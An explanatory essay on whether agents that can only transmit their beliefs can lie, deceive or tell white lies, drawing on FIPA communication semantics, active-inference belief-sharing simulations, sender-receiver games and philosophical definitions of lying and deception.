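# Can agents that can only transmit their beliefs deceive or tell white lies?

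## What it means for messages to carry only beliefs

In belief-only communication, an agent can send a message only if it believes the content. Versions of this rule appear in languages designed for software agents and in simulations of animals that keep watch together, and economists study a similar restriction in their models of disclosure. The rule prevents agents from saying what they disbelieve, but it is unclear how much honesty it ensures, because people also mislead one another in many other ways.

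Suppose Ben has given a talk and asks his colleague Ana whether it was good. Ana thinks it probably wasn't. Many people in her place would say something kind and untrue, but Ana can only tell Ben things she believes. Can she still lie to him, mislead him in some other way, or spare his feelings?

In the formal models, Ana is the sender, who has the information, and Ben is the receiver, who hears from her and then forms a view or acts. The message she sends may be a sentence, a number or any other signal with an agreed meaning. A belief is something Ana takes to be true. She can be more or less sure of it, so the models usually write beliefs as probabilities. Her prior is her probability before she looks at the evidence, and her posterior is her probability after she has taken it into account.

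Suppose Ben's talk is either good or bad, and Ana initially gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. She then notices three signs. The audience listens closely at the start, which is favourable. Later, several people leave and the questions at the end are confused, both of which are unfavourable. Each sign has a 0.7 probability of being correct, meaning favourable if the talk is good and unfavourable if it is bad. Given the quality of the talk, the signs are independent of one another.

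The sum is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of "good" divided by the probability of "bad". Ana starts at 0.5/0.5, which is 1. A favourable sign is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely to come from a good talk as from a bad one, so it multiplies her odds by 7/3. An unfavourable sign multiplies them by 3/7. Altogether:

1 × 7/3 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 3/7

Odds of 3 to 7 correspond to a probability of 3/(3 + 7) = 0.3. Ana's probability that the talk is good rose to 0.7 after the first sign, fell back to 0.5 after the second and fell to 0.3 after the third.

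### Three rules for the sender

The loosest restriction is the sincerity rule. The sender may assert only what it believes, but it chooses what to assert and when to stay silent. Ana gives a probability of only 0.3 to the talk having been good, so she cannot tell Ben that it was good, but she can tell him that it was probably bad. Whether she can drop the "probably" depends on how high a probability must be to count as a belief. Her 0.7 for "bad" is enough if the threshold is two thirds, but not if it is 0.9. She can also mention that the audience listened closely at the start, which she saw and believes, or talk about the weather instead.

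Under the full-answer rule, a sender who is asked a question must report its actual probability for the answer. If Ben asks whether the talk was good and Ana's probability is 0.3, she must say 0.3. This rule removes the problem with thresholds and the option of staying silent, but much of what Ben learns now depends on what he thinks to ask. If he asks only whether people listened at the start, Ana must give a probability for that but doesn't have to say anything about the rest of the hour.

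Under the broadcast rule, the sender's probabilities on a fixed set of topics go out automatically, so Ana doesn't choose what to send or when. If the quality of the talk is one of those topics, Ben receives, without having to ask, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in turn as Ana changes her mind.

Researchers have simulated this last rule, far-fetched as it may sound for colleagues. *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) uses active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways of making an agent's model of the world fit what it observes. In the simulation, three sentinels sit back to back, each able to see about a third of the horizon. They constantly transmit their posteriors about where an intruder is, how near it has come and whether it is a friend or a foe. The signal conveys confidence as well as content, so an unsure sentinel is in effect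 quieter than a sure one. When the sentinels can communicate, the third locates the intruder early from what the first transmits, whereas without communication it forms a precise belief only at the fifth time step, when the intruder enters its own view. The sentinels share beliefs about the intruder but not about where each of them is looking. The simulation illustrates the rule well but is a poor test of it, because no sentinel has a motive to mislead the others.

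### Cheap talk, and the difference between sincere and true

Economists often start from the opposite assumption. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a better-informed sender who signals to a receiver, whose action then determines both their payoffs. Such models are called sender-receiver games. Messages in these games are "cheap talk" when they are free to send, bind nobody and may be false. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) defines cheap talk formally as messages that don't directly affect anybody's payoff. In such a game, Ana could tell Ben the talk was superb even if she thought otherwise. Her messages can be informative if her interests and Ben's overlap to some degree, but there is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, a stable pattern in which her messages carry no information and Ben ignores them.

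Disclosure games, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, are closer to the belief-only rules. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places them at the opposite end of a continuum from cheap talk. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, rules out false claims with a penalty so large that no sender would make one. This is very nearly the sincerity rule, except that the sincerity rule excludes messages the sender doesn't believe rather than messages that are false. The two exclusions coincide in Sobel's basic model, where the sender observes the state of the world directly, but they can differ for Ana, who has only her three signs.

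If the talk was good, at least two of the three signs will be unfavourable about 22 per cent of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216). Ana will then sincerely tell Ben that it was probably bad. A rule that messages must be true would forbid this, but trying harder would not help her follow it, because the signs are her only evidence about the talk. Only someone who already knew how good the talk was could enforce the rule.

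Sincere messages can even make errors grow. *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents that search a network of locations for an object and send each other their posteriors. In one run, two agents started with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. Their confidence in those two locations rose even though the researchers had restricted their movement so that they could learn nothing more about where the object was. In another run, four agents started with a strong belief that the object was at location 1. All of them eventually went there and observed that it was absent, but they could not rule the location out because the beliefs they received from each other outweighed their own observations.

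The cause is double counting. Each agent treats the other's posterior as new evidence, although part of it is a prior they already share. Suppose Carla sat next to Ana, saw the same three signs and also arrived at 0.3. If each woman treats the other's figure as independent evidence, the odds become 3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49, a probability of about 0.16. One more exchange lowers it to about 0.03, even though they have learned nothing new about the talk and each has reported only what she believed.

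Çatal and colleagues found that both effects disappeared when agents left out the prior and sent only what their latest observation contributed. Such an agent reports its evidence but not its overall belief. The researchers chose starting positions that would provoke these failures. In a broader comparison across starting positions, agents that shared posteriors found the object about as often as agents that shared evidence. So sharing beliefs can lead to double counting under some conditions, but that is no reason to think it generally useless.

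### Lies, deception and white lies

The traditional definition of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes as its starting point, has four conditions: the liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false, and a sincere person can say something false without lying. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is elsewhere, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true.

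In ordinary usage, the speaker's belief seems to matter most in deciding whether a statement is a lie. Sobel describes an experiment in which the linguists Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories, covering every combination of three features: whether the statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the four statements they most often called lies were the four that the speaker thought false. Sobel defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, with no condition about intentions. This definition is useful for comparing rules of communication because one can apply it without knowing anything about the hearer.

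Deceiving someone, unlike lying to them, requires actually causing them to hold a false or less accurate belief. Most philosophers add that the deceiver must do this intentionally. Economists have more precise, formal definitions, which compare the beliefs a message produces with those another message would have produced.

A lie may therefore deceive nobody. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, gives the example of an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who is a skilled carpenter. The carpenter sees at once what the floor is worth, so the lie does not deceive. Similarly, if every buyer expects advertisers to exaggerate and allows for this, the exaggerated claims are lies that leave everyone with accurate beliefs.

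People can also deceive without lying, and even without speaking. Kant gives the example of a man who packs a bag as though he were going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. Heidenreich's example is a new estate agent, who can dress and behave like an experienced one. True statements can deceive too. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Her answer is a half-truth, a statement that the speaker believes and has chosen because it will lead the hearer to a false conclusion. The sincerity rule would allow her answer because she believes it.

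A white lie is a lie told to benefit or spare the hearer, or one that harms nobody. Teresa tries on a new dress and asks her husband Jacobo whether it looks good on her. He thinks it is ugly and too tight, but he says yes. He means well, but he intends her to believe him, so his answer is a lie on the traditional definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes white lies from polite untruths, such as a servant telling a visitor "Madam is not at home" and expecting him to understand that Madam would rather not see him. If Ana didn't think Ben's talk was great but told him it was to cheer him up, that would be a white lie.

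Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Those who deny it cite cases like one from the philosopher Thomas Carson, in which a college dean punishes cheating only when the student admits to it. A student who has cheated knows this and denies everything. He doesn't intend the dean to believe him, and may even enjoy thinking that the dean knows he cheated. Carson holds that the student lies, because he vouches for the truth of something he believes is false. Some opponents reply that the student does intend to deceive. Others doubt that he can vouch for a statement when he thinks the dean already knows it is false.

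This dispute matters little for belief-only communication, because the student asserts something he disbelieves, which the sincerity rule forbids whichever side is right about the word "lie". Another departure from the traditional definition matters more. Some philosophers count any statement made with the intention to deceive as a lie, even a truthful one. By that definition, Mary lied to John, and a rule that only limits speakers to stating their beliefs could not end lying.

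### What the restriction might achieve

Four views are examined here, and they could all be right. One is that the restriction rules out lying in the usual sense, because none of the three rules lets Ana tell Ben that she thinks his talk was good when she doesn't. Another is that she can still deceive him by choosing what to mention, since the sincerity rule lets her describe the attentive audience at the start and leave out the people who walked away.

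Dishonesty may also occur earlier, when an agent forms its beliefs. If Ana had left after the first sign, her posterior would have been 0.7, and she could have sincerely reported that figure to Ben. The last view is that nobody can check whether the rule is being followed. When Ben hears "0.3", he has no way to see whether Ana actually believes it.

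## The case that such agents cannot lie

If Ana can tell Ben only what she believes, a short argument shows that she cannot lie to him:

1. To lie, Ana must assert something that she believes to be false.
2. The rule lets her assert something only if she believes it.
3. She cannot believe a claim and also believe that it is false.
4. So nothing that she can assert is a lie.

The argument doesn't depend on her motives or on how Ben reacts, so it rules out kind lies as well as cruel ones, and lies that would have fooled nobody. It does depend on the usual meaning of "lie", so philosophers who count a truthful statement as a lie when the speaker means it to deceive will reject the first step.

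The third step is not obvious, since people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. The formal models exclude such contradictions. If believing a claim means giving it a probability above a threshold of at least one half, Ana cannot believe both that the talk was good and that it wasn't, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

The models support the second step in different ways. Designers of software agents wrote the rule into the definitions of the agents' messages, so a sender that breaks it misuses the language. The active inference simulations have no such rule, because an agent's beliefs directly produce its messages.

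### Sincerity by definition

In the 1990s, computer scientists designed agent communication languages so that programs from different makers could trade, negotiate and pass work to one another. Each message in these languages has a type, such as "inform" or "request", and content. France Télécom developed one such language, Arcol, in the early 1990s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, drew heavily on Arcol for a common standard. For each type of message, FIPA (2000) sets out the conditions under which an agent can send it and the effect the agent is trying to achieve.

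The most basic type is "inform". When agent i informs agent j that a proposition φ is true, the definition is:

Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that agent i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that agent j believes either φ or its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but leans one way. The other symbols stand for "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Agent i must believe φ and must not already think that j has a view about it. The aim is for j to believe φ too, which FIPA calls the "rational effect" because it is i's reason for sending the message. This may not happen, since it depends on how sincere and reliable j takes i to be.

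FIPA's example is a message about the weather. If i believes that it is raining and has no idea whether j knows, both parts of the precondition hold and i can inform j that it is raining. If i believes that it is dry but would like j to stay at home, the first part fails and i cannot inform j that it is raining. The first part also fails if i has no idea what the weather is like, so the definition excludes bluffing as well as lying.

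The second part of the precondition concerns relevance rather than honesty, as it stops i from telling j something that i thinks j already knows. If i thinks that j is unsure about φ, i should send a "confirm" message instead. If i thinks that j is mistaken, for example in believing that sharks are mammals, it should send a "disconfirm" message. The sender must believe what it confirms and disbelieve what it disconfirms, so neither message type lets it avoid the sincerity condition.

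FIPA's definition of informing and the traditional definition of lying both involve a statement, an addressee and an intention that the addressee believe the statement. In FIPA, the intention follows from a general principle that an agent which intends to send a message also intends its rational effect. But an informing agent must believe the statement, while a liar believes it is false. An agent cannot hold both beliefs, because FIPA uses KD45, a standard logic of belief in which an agent never believes a proposition and its negation at the same time.

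An agent that doesn't yet meet the precondition can try to meet it. FIPA requires an agent that intends an act either to believe that the act is feasible or to intend to reach that belief. Normally, an agent that wants to tell j about the weather would check it first. Taken literally, though, the principle would also let an agent that intends to report rain try to convince itself that it is raining.

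### Promises, requests and refusals

FIPA's agents can report that something is probably true without using numerical probabilities. They can inform others of their own leanings because, in this logic, an agent has a belief, a leaning or an intention exactly when it believes that it has one.

The same principle excludes lying promises. A promise is not obviously something that one can believe or disbelieve, but FIPA treats it as a report of an intention. It defines agreeing to a request as follows:

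i agrees to do a once φ holds = i informs j that Iᵢ Done(a, φ)

Iᵢ means that i intends something, and Done(a, φ) means that the action a has taken place and that φ was true just before it. Suppose a scheduling program asks a robot to deliver a box that it doesn't intend to deliver. The robot is never wrong about its own intentions, so it doesn't believe that it intends to deliver the box. The precondition for "inform" therefore fails, and the robot cannot agree. A robot that intends to deliver the box when it agrees can still break its word, because it may drop the intention later if it finds that it cannot get there.

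FIPA reduces several other types of message to reports in this way. An agent that makes an offer, such as to sell 50 boxes of plums for $5, informs the other agent that it will intend to sell them if the other wants it to. An agent that accepts an offer informs the other that it intends the offer to go ahead. An agent that sends a "request-when" informs the receiver that it intends the receiver to act as soon as some condition holds.

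FIPA's standard defines a plain request separately, but the principle about rational effects requires it to be sincere too. The rational effect of a request is that the other agent performs the action, so an agent that intends to make the request must also intend the other agent to act. Ana could not ask Ben to send her his slides while hoping that he would forget. Arcol went further and treated a request as telling the other agent that the speaker intended it to act.

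An agent also can't get another agent to lie for it. In FIPA, an agent can send a "proxy" message asking another to pass something on. If Ana asks Carla to inform Ben that the talk was good, Carla can do so only if she believes it herself. FIPA also describes a weaker version for when Carla doesn't believe it, in which she tells Ben only that Ana intends to inform him that the talk was good.

All of this is a version of the sincerity rule, because an agent does not have to answer. In FIPA's example, Harry is planning a barbecue and asks Sally whether it is raining. He can hope she will tell him, but he cannot count on it, since she is independent and may be busy.

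Openly declining to answer is harder to reconcile with sincerity than silence is. FIPA lets an agent that doesn't want to reveal its belief send a "refuse" message without an informative reason. But it also defines refusing as telling the other agent that the action is not feasible. If Ana knows the answer to Ben's question and could give it, refusing means telling him something she believes is false. One solution is to count an action as feasible only if the agent has permission to do it, and FIPA mentions insufficient privileges as grounds for refusing. Without some reading like this, Ana would have to stay silent to withhold the answer sincerely.

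FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but leaves these cases outside the standard. It had no method for testing whether a program conforms to the definitions, and critics object that outsiders cannot tell what a program believes. FIPA does not require a program to store its beliefs and intentions explicitly. In a simple database agent, they can be implicit in how the programmer wrote it.

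So these agents cannot lie in roughly the sense that a bishop in chess cannot move straight ahead. A player can push the piece forward, but that isn't a move in the game. Similarly, a programmer can make a program send "it is raining" when it believes the day is dry, but on a strict reading of FIPA's definition, the program has not informed anybody of anything. A dishonest program could still mislead the receiver, because under FIPA's principles an agent that receives an "inform" is entitled to conclude that the sender believes the content.

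### Sincerity by construction

The three sentinels that Friston and colleagues simulated cannot break a sincerity rule, because sending a signal is not one of the actions they choose.

An agent in active inference has a generative model, a set of probabilities describing how the state of the world gives rise to what the agent observes. It uses this model in reverse to form beliefs about the world from its observations. It adopts the beliefs that minimise free energy, a quantity that is lower when the beliefs account well for the observations and higher when they are far from the agent's previous beliefs. It chooses actions according to the free energy it expects them to produce. For the sentinels, this means looking wherever they expect to learn most.

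The intruder can be in any of nine positions around the sentinels and at either of two distances. The sentinels cannot see movement, so they have to infer it from successive positions. They can tell friend from foe only at close range. Each sentinel can also hear the other two, but what it hears, unlike what it sees, depends on where they believe the intruder is rather than where it actually is.

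Friston and colleagues connect beliefs to sounds with an "identity mapping". It works as if there were nine calls, one for each position. A sentinel that gives position 1 a probability of 0.7 and position 2 a probability of 0.3 makes the first call at strength 0.7 and the second at strength 0.3, so the sound copies the belief. A different pairing of calls and positions would work just as well if all three sentinels used it.

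A sentinel controls only where it looks. It makes its calls at every time step, and under the mapping it cannot make the second call while believing that the intruder is in position 1. To lie, a speaker has to choose a message that doesn't match her belief, and the sentinels never choose a message.

### How the sentinels combine their beliefs

The model also needs a rule for what a sentinel does with the beliefs it receives. With only two possible positions, left and right, the rule is easiest to follow in odds:

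new odds = own odds × second sentinel's odds × third sentinel's odds

Friston and colleagues add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same result, and their version covers all nine positions. A sentinel's own odds already reflect its latest observation, what it believed before and what it expects to happen next.

Suppose one sentinel is almost certain that the intruder is on the left, at odds of 99 to 1, while the other two lean towards the right and each put the odds on "left" at 1 to 2. Multiplying the odds gives 99 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 25 to 1 for "left", a probability of 0.96. The confident sentinel outweighs the other two together. That is sensible if it has just seen the intruder, but the same would happen if its confidence were misplaced.

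All three sentinels arrive at the same belief because they multiply the same three numbers. Friston and colleagues show that this shared belief minimises the free energy of the group as a whole, and liken the outcome to a "hive mind".

In active inference, however, a separate agent has a boundary, called a Markov blanket, and the outside world can influence its beliefs only through what it observes. If the sentinels exchanged beliefs directly, no boundary would separate them, and they would no longer count as individual agents. Friston and colleagues therefore have them communicate by sound, which keeps them separate. Their equations show that, with the identity mapping, hearing the calls changes a sentinel's beliefs exactly as direct exchange would.

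For the comparison without communication, Friston and colleagues made the sounds completely uninformative. Hearing one another helped the second and third sentinels locate the intruder sooner and turn towards it before they could see it.

Free energy was lower when the sentinels communicated, except for the first sentinel at the third step. Friston and colleagues suggest that the other two had distracted it slightly. The effect is small, but it shows that even a sincere message can leave a well-informed listener worse off.

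Communication made a larger difference to learning. In another pair of simulations, one sentinel began without knowing how to interpret what it saw. When it could hear the two experienced sentinels, it learned in about 64 episodes, and its conclusions were then indistinguishable from theirs. When it couldn't hear them, it was still not competent after 512 episodes.

The guarantee against lying comes from how Friston and colleagues built the sentinels, not from active inference itself. They mention an alternative design in which an agent would select its words as actions, based on their expected free energy, just as the sentinels choose where to look. If such an agent also preferred some outcomes to others, a false word might sometimes serve it better than a true one, and something other than the identity mapping would have to stop it from using the false word.

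Requiring messages to take the form of beliefs would not be enough to rule out lying. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, argue that messages in AI systems based on active inference must be the parameters of probability distributions, so that they always include a measure of uncertainty. But if Ana gives a claim a probability of 0.3, she could report 0.9 and her message would still have the right format.

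### Sincere agents can still be wrong

The sentinels' rule for combining beliefs is open to the same double counting as Ana and Carla's exchange. Suppose all three start with odds of 4 to 1 that an intruder will be on the left, perhaps because intruders usually come that way, and none of them has seen anything yet. Each transmits its odds and multiplies:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Odds of 64 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64/65, or 0.985. The sentinels started at 4/5, or 0.8, and should have stayed there because nobody has observed anything. If they repeat the exchange from their new odds, they reach 64 × 64 × 64, or 262,144 to 1, even though every message exactly reports what its sender believes.

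If n agents share prior odds of r, the rule counts those odds n times instead of once, which multiplies the result by an extra factor of rⁿ⁻¹. With three agents and prior odds of 4 to 1, that factor is 4², or 16. If the prior odds are even, r is 1 and there is no error. The error therefore grows with the number of agents and the strength of their shared prior.

Friston and colleagues prevented the sentinels from hearing their own calls so that no sentinel would count its own belief twice in a single exchange. By the second exchange, though, what a sentinel hears from the others already includes what it told them in the first, so it counts its own opinion again as if it were new information.

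They also acknowledge that agents take on one another's priors. They distinguish belief sharing from ordinary Bayesian updating, in which agents who combine independent observations can still end up with different beliefs because they started with different priors. Belief sharing produces a consensus instead. This probably did little harm in their main simulation because the first sentinel could see the intruder from the start, so the belief that spread through the group was correct.

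Timing is another source of error. The sentinels make their calls at the same moment as the world produces new sights, so each call is a forecast of the intruder's current position, based on observations up to the previous time step. If the intruder turned round unexpectedly, all three sentinels could sincerely broadcast the wrong position.

Çatal and colleagues call the two failures in their search simulations an "echo chamber", in which agents grow more confident without new evidence, and "self-doubt", in which they discount what they have seen themselves. Agents usually stay in an echo chamber unless they all change their minds enough at the same time.

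The accuracy of the agents' eyesight helps to explain the self-doubt. When an agent is at the object's location, it has a 0.8 probability of seeing the object and a 0.2 probability of missing it. At any other location, it has a 0.8 probability of correctly seeing nothing. Seeing nothing therefore multiplies the odds that the object is there by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent sees nothing while three others each report odds of 4 to 1 that the object is there. The combined effect is:

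1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

The agent has looked at an empty spot, yet its odds that the object is there have risen sixteenfold. If the other three reports all rest on the same old assumption, together they should count as one report at most, and the agent's own observation would then cancel them out.

In Çatal and colleagues' remedy, "likelihood sharing", agents send only what the latest observation contributes. The sentinels in the example have seen nothing, so each would transmit odds of 1 to 1. The calculation becomes 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, and the probability stays at 0.8.

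In the search task, each agent reports its location and what its view from there suggests about the object. The receiver updates its beliefs as if it had looked from that location itself. In a comparison covering every combination of starting positions and object locations, agents that shared either likelihoods or posteriors found the object more often than agents that didn't communicate or that moved at random.

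When agents share likelihoods, a message can conflict with the sender's overall belief. An agent may be convinced that the object is at location 1, look there, see nothing and still think it is probably there. Its likelihood message will nevertheless count against location 1. The sender is sincere if everyone takes the message as a report of the latest observation, but a receiver who took it for the sender's overall opinion would wrongly conclude that the sender thinks the object is elsewhere.

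### Agents that infer beliefs instead of receiving them

Sharing posteriors and sharing likelihoods both require the agents to describe the world in the same terms. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, regard this as a serious limitation. They also point out that people often work out what others believe by watching them, without explicitly exchanging information. Their simulated agents have no shared model and no channel for messages.

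One agent has a "theory of mind", meaning it can represent another agent as having different beliefs and goals from its own. It keeps one set of beliefs about the world and another about what the other agent believes. When it plans, it first predicts what the other agent will do, given that agent's beliefs, then looks for its own best response. It also predicts what each agent will observe as a result and how their beliefs will change.

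Pitliya and colleagues tested this on a grid of nine squares. In one task, two agents in opposite corners have to swap places, and the shortest route for both runs through the central square. If neither agent has theory of mind, they collide there and get stuck. If one has it, that agent predicts that the other will go through the middle and takes a longer route.

In the second task, both agents know there is an apple in one corner but don't know where else apples might be. Without theory of mind, they both go for the same apple and only one eats it. An agent with theory of mind leaves that apple to the other and finds one elsewhere. The grid is very small, and the researchers present the simulations as a proof of concept.

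These agents cannot lie, if only because they cannot assert anything, but they may have more scope for deception than the sentinels. If one agent infers another's beliefs from its movements, the other could in principle move in a way that gives a false impression, and a rule about messages would not prevent this. An agent with theory of mind can also represent the other as holding a false belief and predict which observations would change it. Pitliya and colleagues use these abilities for cooperation, but an agent would also need them to deceive.

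## Whether a lie can be defined when use fixes meaning

Saying that an agent "cannot lie" usually means that something prevents it from lying. For example, FIPA's definitions don't allow an agent to report that it is raining unless it believes that it is. The phrase could also mean that no message the agent might send would count as a lie.

A ban on lying makes sense only if a message keeps its meaning when somebody misuses it. "It is raining" has to mean that it is raining even when the speaker knows it isn't. One influential account of how signals get their meanings makes it unclear whether they can keep those meanings when misused.

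### How signals acquire meaning

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a sender-receiver game in which agents with no language could arrive at one. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, illustrate it with a husband who phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet. Both are better off if he brings an umbrella only when it rains. Suppose they have no words for the weather and she can send only one of two meaningless signals, A or B. They succeed every time if she sends A for rain and B for sunshine, and he brings the umbrella only when he hears A. The reverse code works just as well. Neither can gain by departing from a code that the other follows, so whichever one they settle on tends to last. If they settle on the first code, A means rain, but only because of how they use it.

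Lewis's agents choose their code by reasoning, but Brian Skyrms showed that much simpler agents could find one by trial and error. In one version, the sender has an urn for rain and an urn for sunshine, each containing a ball marked A and a ball marked B. She draws from the urn that matches the weather and sends the signal on the ball. The receiver has an urn for each signal and draws his action in the same way. After a success, each returns the ball they drew and adds another like it, which makes the same choice more likely next time. If rain and sunshine are equally likely, this procedure leads to a reliable code with probability 1, though nobody can predict which one.

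Use can give signals meaning only if the sender and receiver share interests. Zack Davis, in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, considers a sender who gains when the receiver guesses wrong. If the receiver could learn anything from her signals, the sender would have a reason to change them, so no code would form.

Skyrms describes a signal's content by how it changes the probability of each state of the world:

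log₂ [P(state given the signal) ÷ P(state)]

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and minus infinity if it rules the state out. If rain and sunshine both start with a probability of 0.5 and the couple's code is perfect, signal A gets 1 for rain and minus infinity for sunshine. Skyrms takes a signal to mean that the true state is one of those it doesn't rule out, so A means that it is raining.

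### When no signal can be false

Birch proves in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that no signal can be false on this account. A false signal would have to rule out a state but occur in that state. But Skyrms equates probabilities with frequencies, so a signal rules out a state only if senders never send it in that state. If the wife sends A on a single sunny day, A no longer rules out sunshine and now means "rain or sunshine", which is true whatever the weather.

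One remedy would be to let A mean rain if it makes rain, say, 99 per cent probable. Birch, following the philosopher Fred Dretske, rejects this partly because two claims that are each 99 per cent probable may be only 98 per cent probable together, so a signal could mean each of them without meaning both.

Davis raises the same difficulty with a speaker who says "dog" in front of a child, pointing to a dog four times in five and to a tree one time in five. The child might conclude that "dog" means "a dog with probability 0.8 and a tree with probability 0.2", that it means a dog and the speaker lies one time in five, or even that it means a tree and the speaker lies four times in five. All three conclusions fit the same frequencies. A theory based only on frequencies seems to favour the first, on which the speaker never lies.

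Still, knowing how often people lie doesn't make their lies harmless. A commenter on Davis's post imagines a population in which 49 per cent of people are good and truthful, 49 per cent are evil and truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. If you ask a stranger whether he is good and he says yes, the probability that he is good rises from 0.49 to 49/51, or 0.96. If he is an evil liar, his answer has made you more confident of something false, even though you knew exactly how many liars there were. Someone who thinks that use fixes meaning can reply that "yes" means "I am good or an evil liar", which is true. The theory is then consistent with the example, but it has no word for what the lying stranger did.

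### Fixing the language first

Sobel avoids the problem by assuming that the players share a language before the game begins. For every set of possible states, there is a message that everyone understands to mean that the true state is in that set. The message keeps this meaning even if the sender misuses it or the receiver disbelieves it. A message is a lie if the true state is outside its set, true if the state is inside, and "the whole truth" if the set contains only that state. If "dog" means a dog in the shared language, Davis's speaker lies whenever she calls a tree a "dog", however often she does so.

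Treating messages as sets also separates lies from omissions. Suppose the weather can be dry, drizzly or pouring. In a downpour, "it is dry" is a lie, while "it is wet" is true but leaves open that it is only drizzling. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, would call the first an outright lie and the second a lie of omission. Sobel prefers not to call omissions lies. The sincerity rule in belief-only communication lets an agent say "it is wet" in a downpour, so anyone who counts omissions as lies must accept that the rule permits some lying.

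An observer could not tell from the players' behaviour alone which language they share. In a model that Srivastava and colleagues use, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver tries to guess it. Suppose the sender wants the receiver to guess 0.1 too high. In one equilibrium, she reveals only whether the number is below or above 0.3, and he guesses 0.15 or 0.65. When the number is exactly 0.3, she wants him to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so she has no reason to move the dividing line.

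If her two messages are "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", she is vague but always truthful. Sobel proves that the players would still be in equilibrium if they swapped the labels and the receiver read each message as its opposite. Every message would then be a lie, but the receiver's guesses would be just as good.

Sobel takes the shared language as given, however, which leaves open why a word should keep its meaning when many people misuse it.

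### Taking meaning from cooperation

Skyrms and Barrett suggest looking for a signal's meaning in situations where the sender and receiver want the same outcome. "Wolf" gets its meaning from people who warn one another about wolves. The boy who cries wolf contributes nothing to that meaning, and Skyrms and Barrett hold that this would still be true if false cries became more common than in the story.

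They used a simulation to test whether a code could survive lying. It was inspired by capuchin monkeys, which sometimes give false predator alarms and take the food that others abandon. Two agents first learned signals for "predator" and "no predator" by the urn method. The sender could then override her usual signal, and on a quarter of occasions she could profit from a false alarm. She typically learned to lie, succeeding on about 90 per cent of those occasions, and the receiver kept fleeing when he heard the alarm.

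The frequency of predators helps to explain why he did. A predator was present half the time, so even if the sender lied at every opportunity, two thirds of her alarms would be genuine (0.5/(0.5 + 0.25)). When opportunities to lie were much more common, the lies eventually destroyed the code. While the code lasts, Skyrms and Barrett can say that the alarm means "predator" and that some alarms are lies. If meaning were simply use, the alarm would mean "predator, or a chance to steal your food", so it would never be false.

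Birch instead takes a signal's meaning from the nearest "separating equilibrium", a stable pattern in which each state has its own signal. False signals are possible because actual use can fall short of this pattern. The two proposals often agree, but Skyrms and Barrett point out that Birch's can assign a signal to a state in which nobody sends it, if the nearest separating equilibrium uses it there. Their own proposal does not apply where the sender and receiver never have a common interest.

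### Misleading signals without fixed meanings

Skyrms also offers a definition of deception that doesn't need fixed meanings. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Suppose Davis's child thinks a dog and a tree are equally likely before she hears "dog". Hearing it lowers her probability for a tree from 0.5 to 0.2. If the speaker is pointing to a tree, the word misleads her, even if she knows exactly how the speaker uses it.

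Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that Skyrms's definition covers too much. Suppose a ball is hidden under one of three cups. You turn over the third and find nothing, so your probabilities change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and you now think the ball is more likely to be under it than you did before. By Skyrms's definition you have been misled, even though you have only learned that the ball isn't under the third cup. Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

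Their correction has the awkward result that mimicry can stop being deceptive once its victims adapt to it. Some predatory fireflies imitate the mating flash of another species and eat the males that approach. In Davis's version, a male entering a new area assigns a probability of 1/3 to a mate, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. When the imitation is new, he takes a flash as proof of a mate, so his probability for a predator falls to 0. Once his species has adapted, a flash leaves him with 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. His probability for a predator has doubled, so a flash from a predator leaves him better informed. Fallis and Lewis accept this result and count the flash as only sneaky. In another paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they propose a new account of meaning on which such mimicry does mislead.

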